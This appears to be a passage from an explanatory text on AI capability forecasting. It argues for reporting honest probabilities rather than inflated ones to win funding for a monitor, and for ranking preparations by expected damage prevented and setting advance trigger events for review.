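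This is why the first team should not report the ability as likely just because it is worth preparing for. Suppose it announces 96% to get the monitor funded. The second team believes the figure and starts relying on the model, which is the more dangerous mistake and loses about 49 weeks on average. The exaggeration would also damage the first team's record. If 46% is right, an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25 and the inflated one has 0.50. The team can get the monitor funded by publishing the potential losses alongside the honest probability.

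Military planners already separate how likely an event is from whether to prepare for it. Sarma and colleagues note that governments plan for an attack like that of 11 September 2001 even when they consider it unlikely. They also point out that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast about AI and make different choices, because they weigh security risks and the benefits of innovation differently.

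No team can prepare for everything with a 6% chance of happening. When several preparations compete for the same people, it makes sense to rank them by how much damage each would prevent on average per week of work. At 46%, the monitor prevents on average about 74 weeks of damage (0.46 × 160) for ten weeks of work. A preparation for something with a 5% chance could still rank higher if it prevented enough damage or took only a day.

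Some preparations can also wait for a warning. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance which observable events should trigger a review, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. For the monitor, the trigger might be a score of 60% on the stories. That works only if more than ten weeks then remain, since the monitor takes that long to build. The team also has to allow for the possibility that a laboratory had the model for months before anyone outside could test it.
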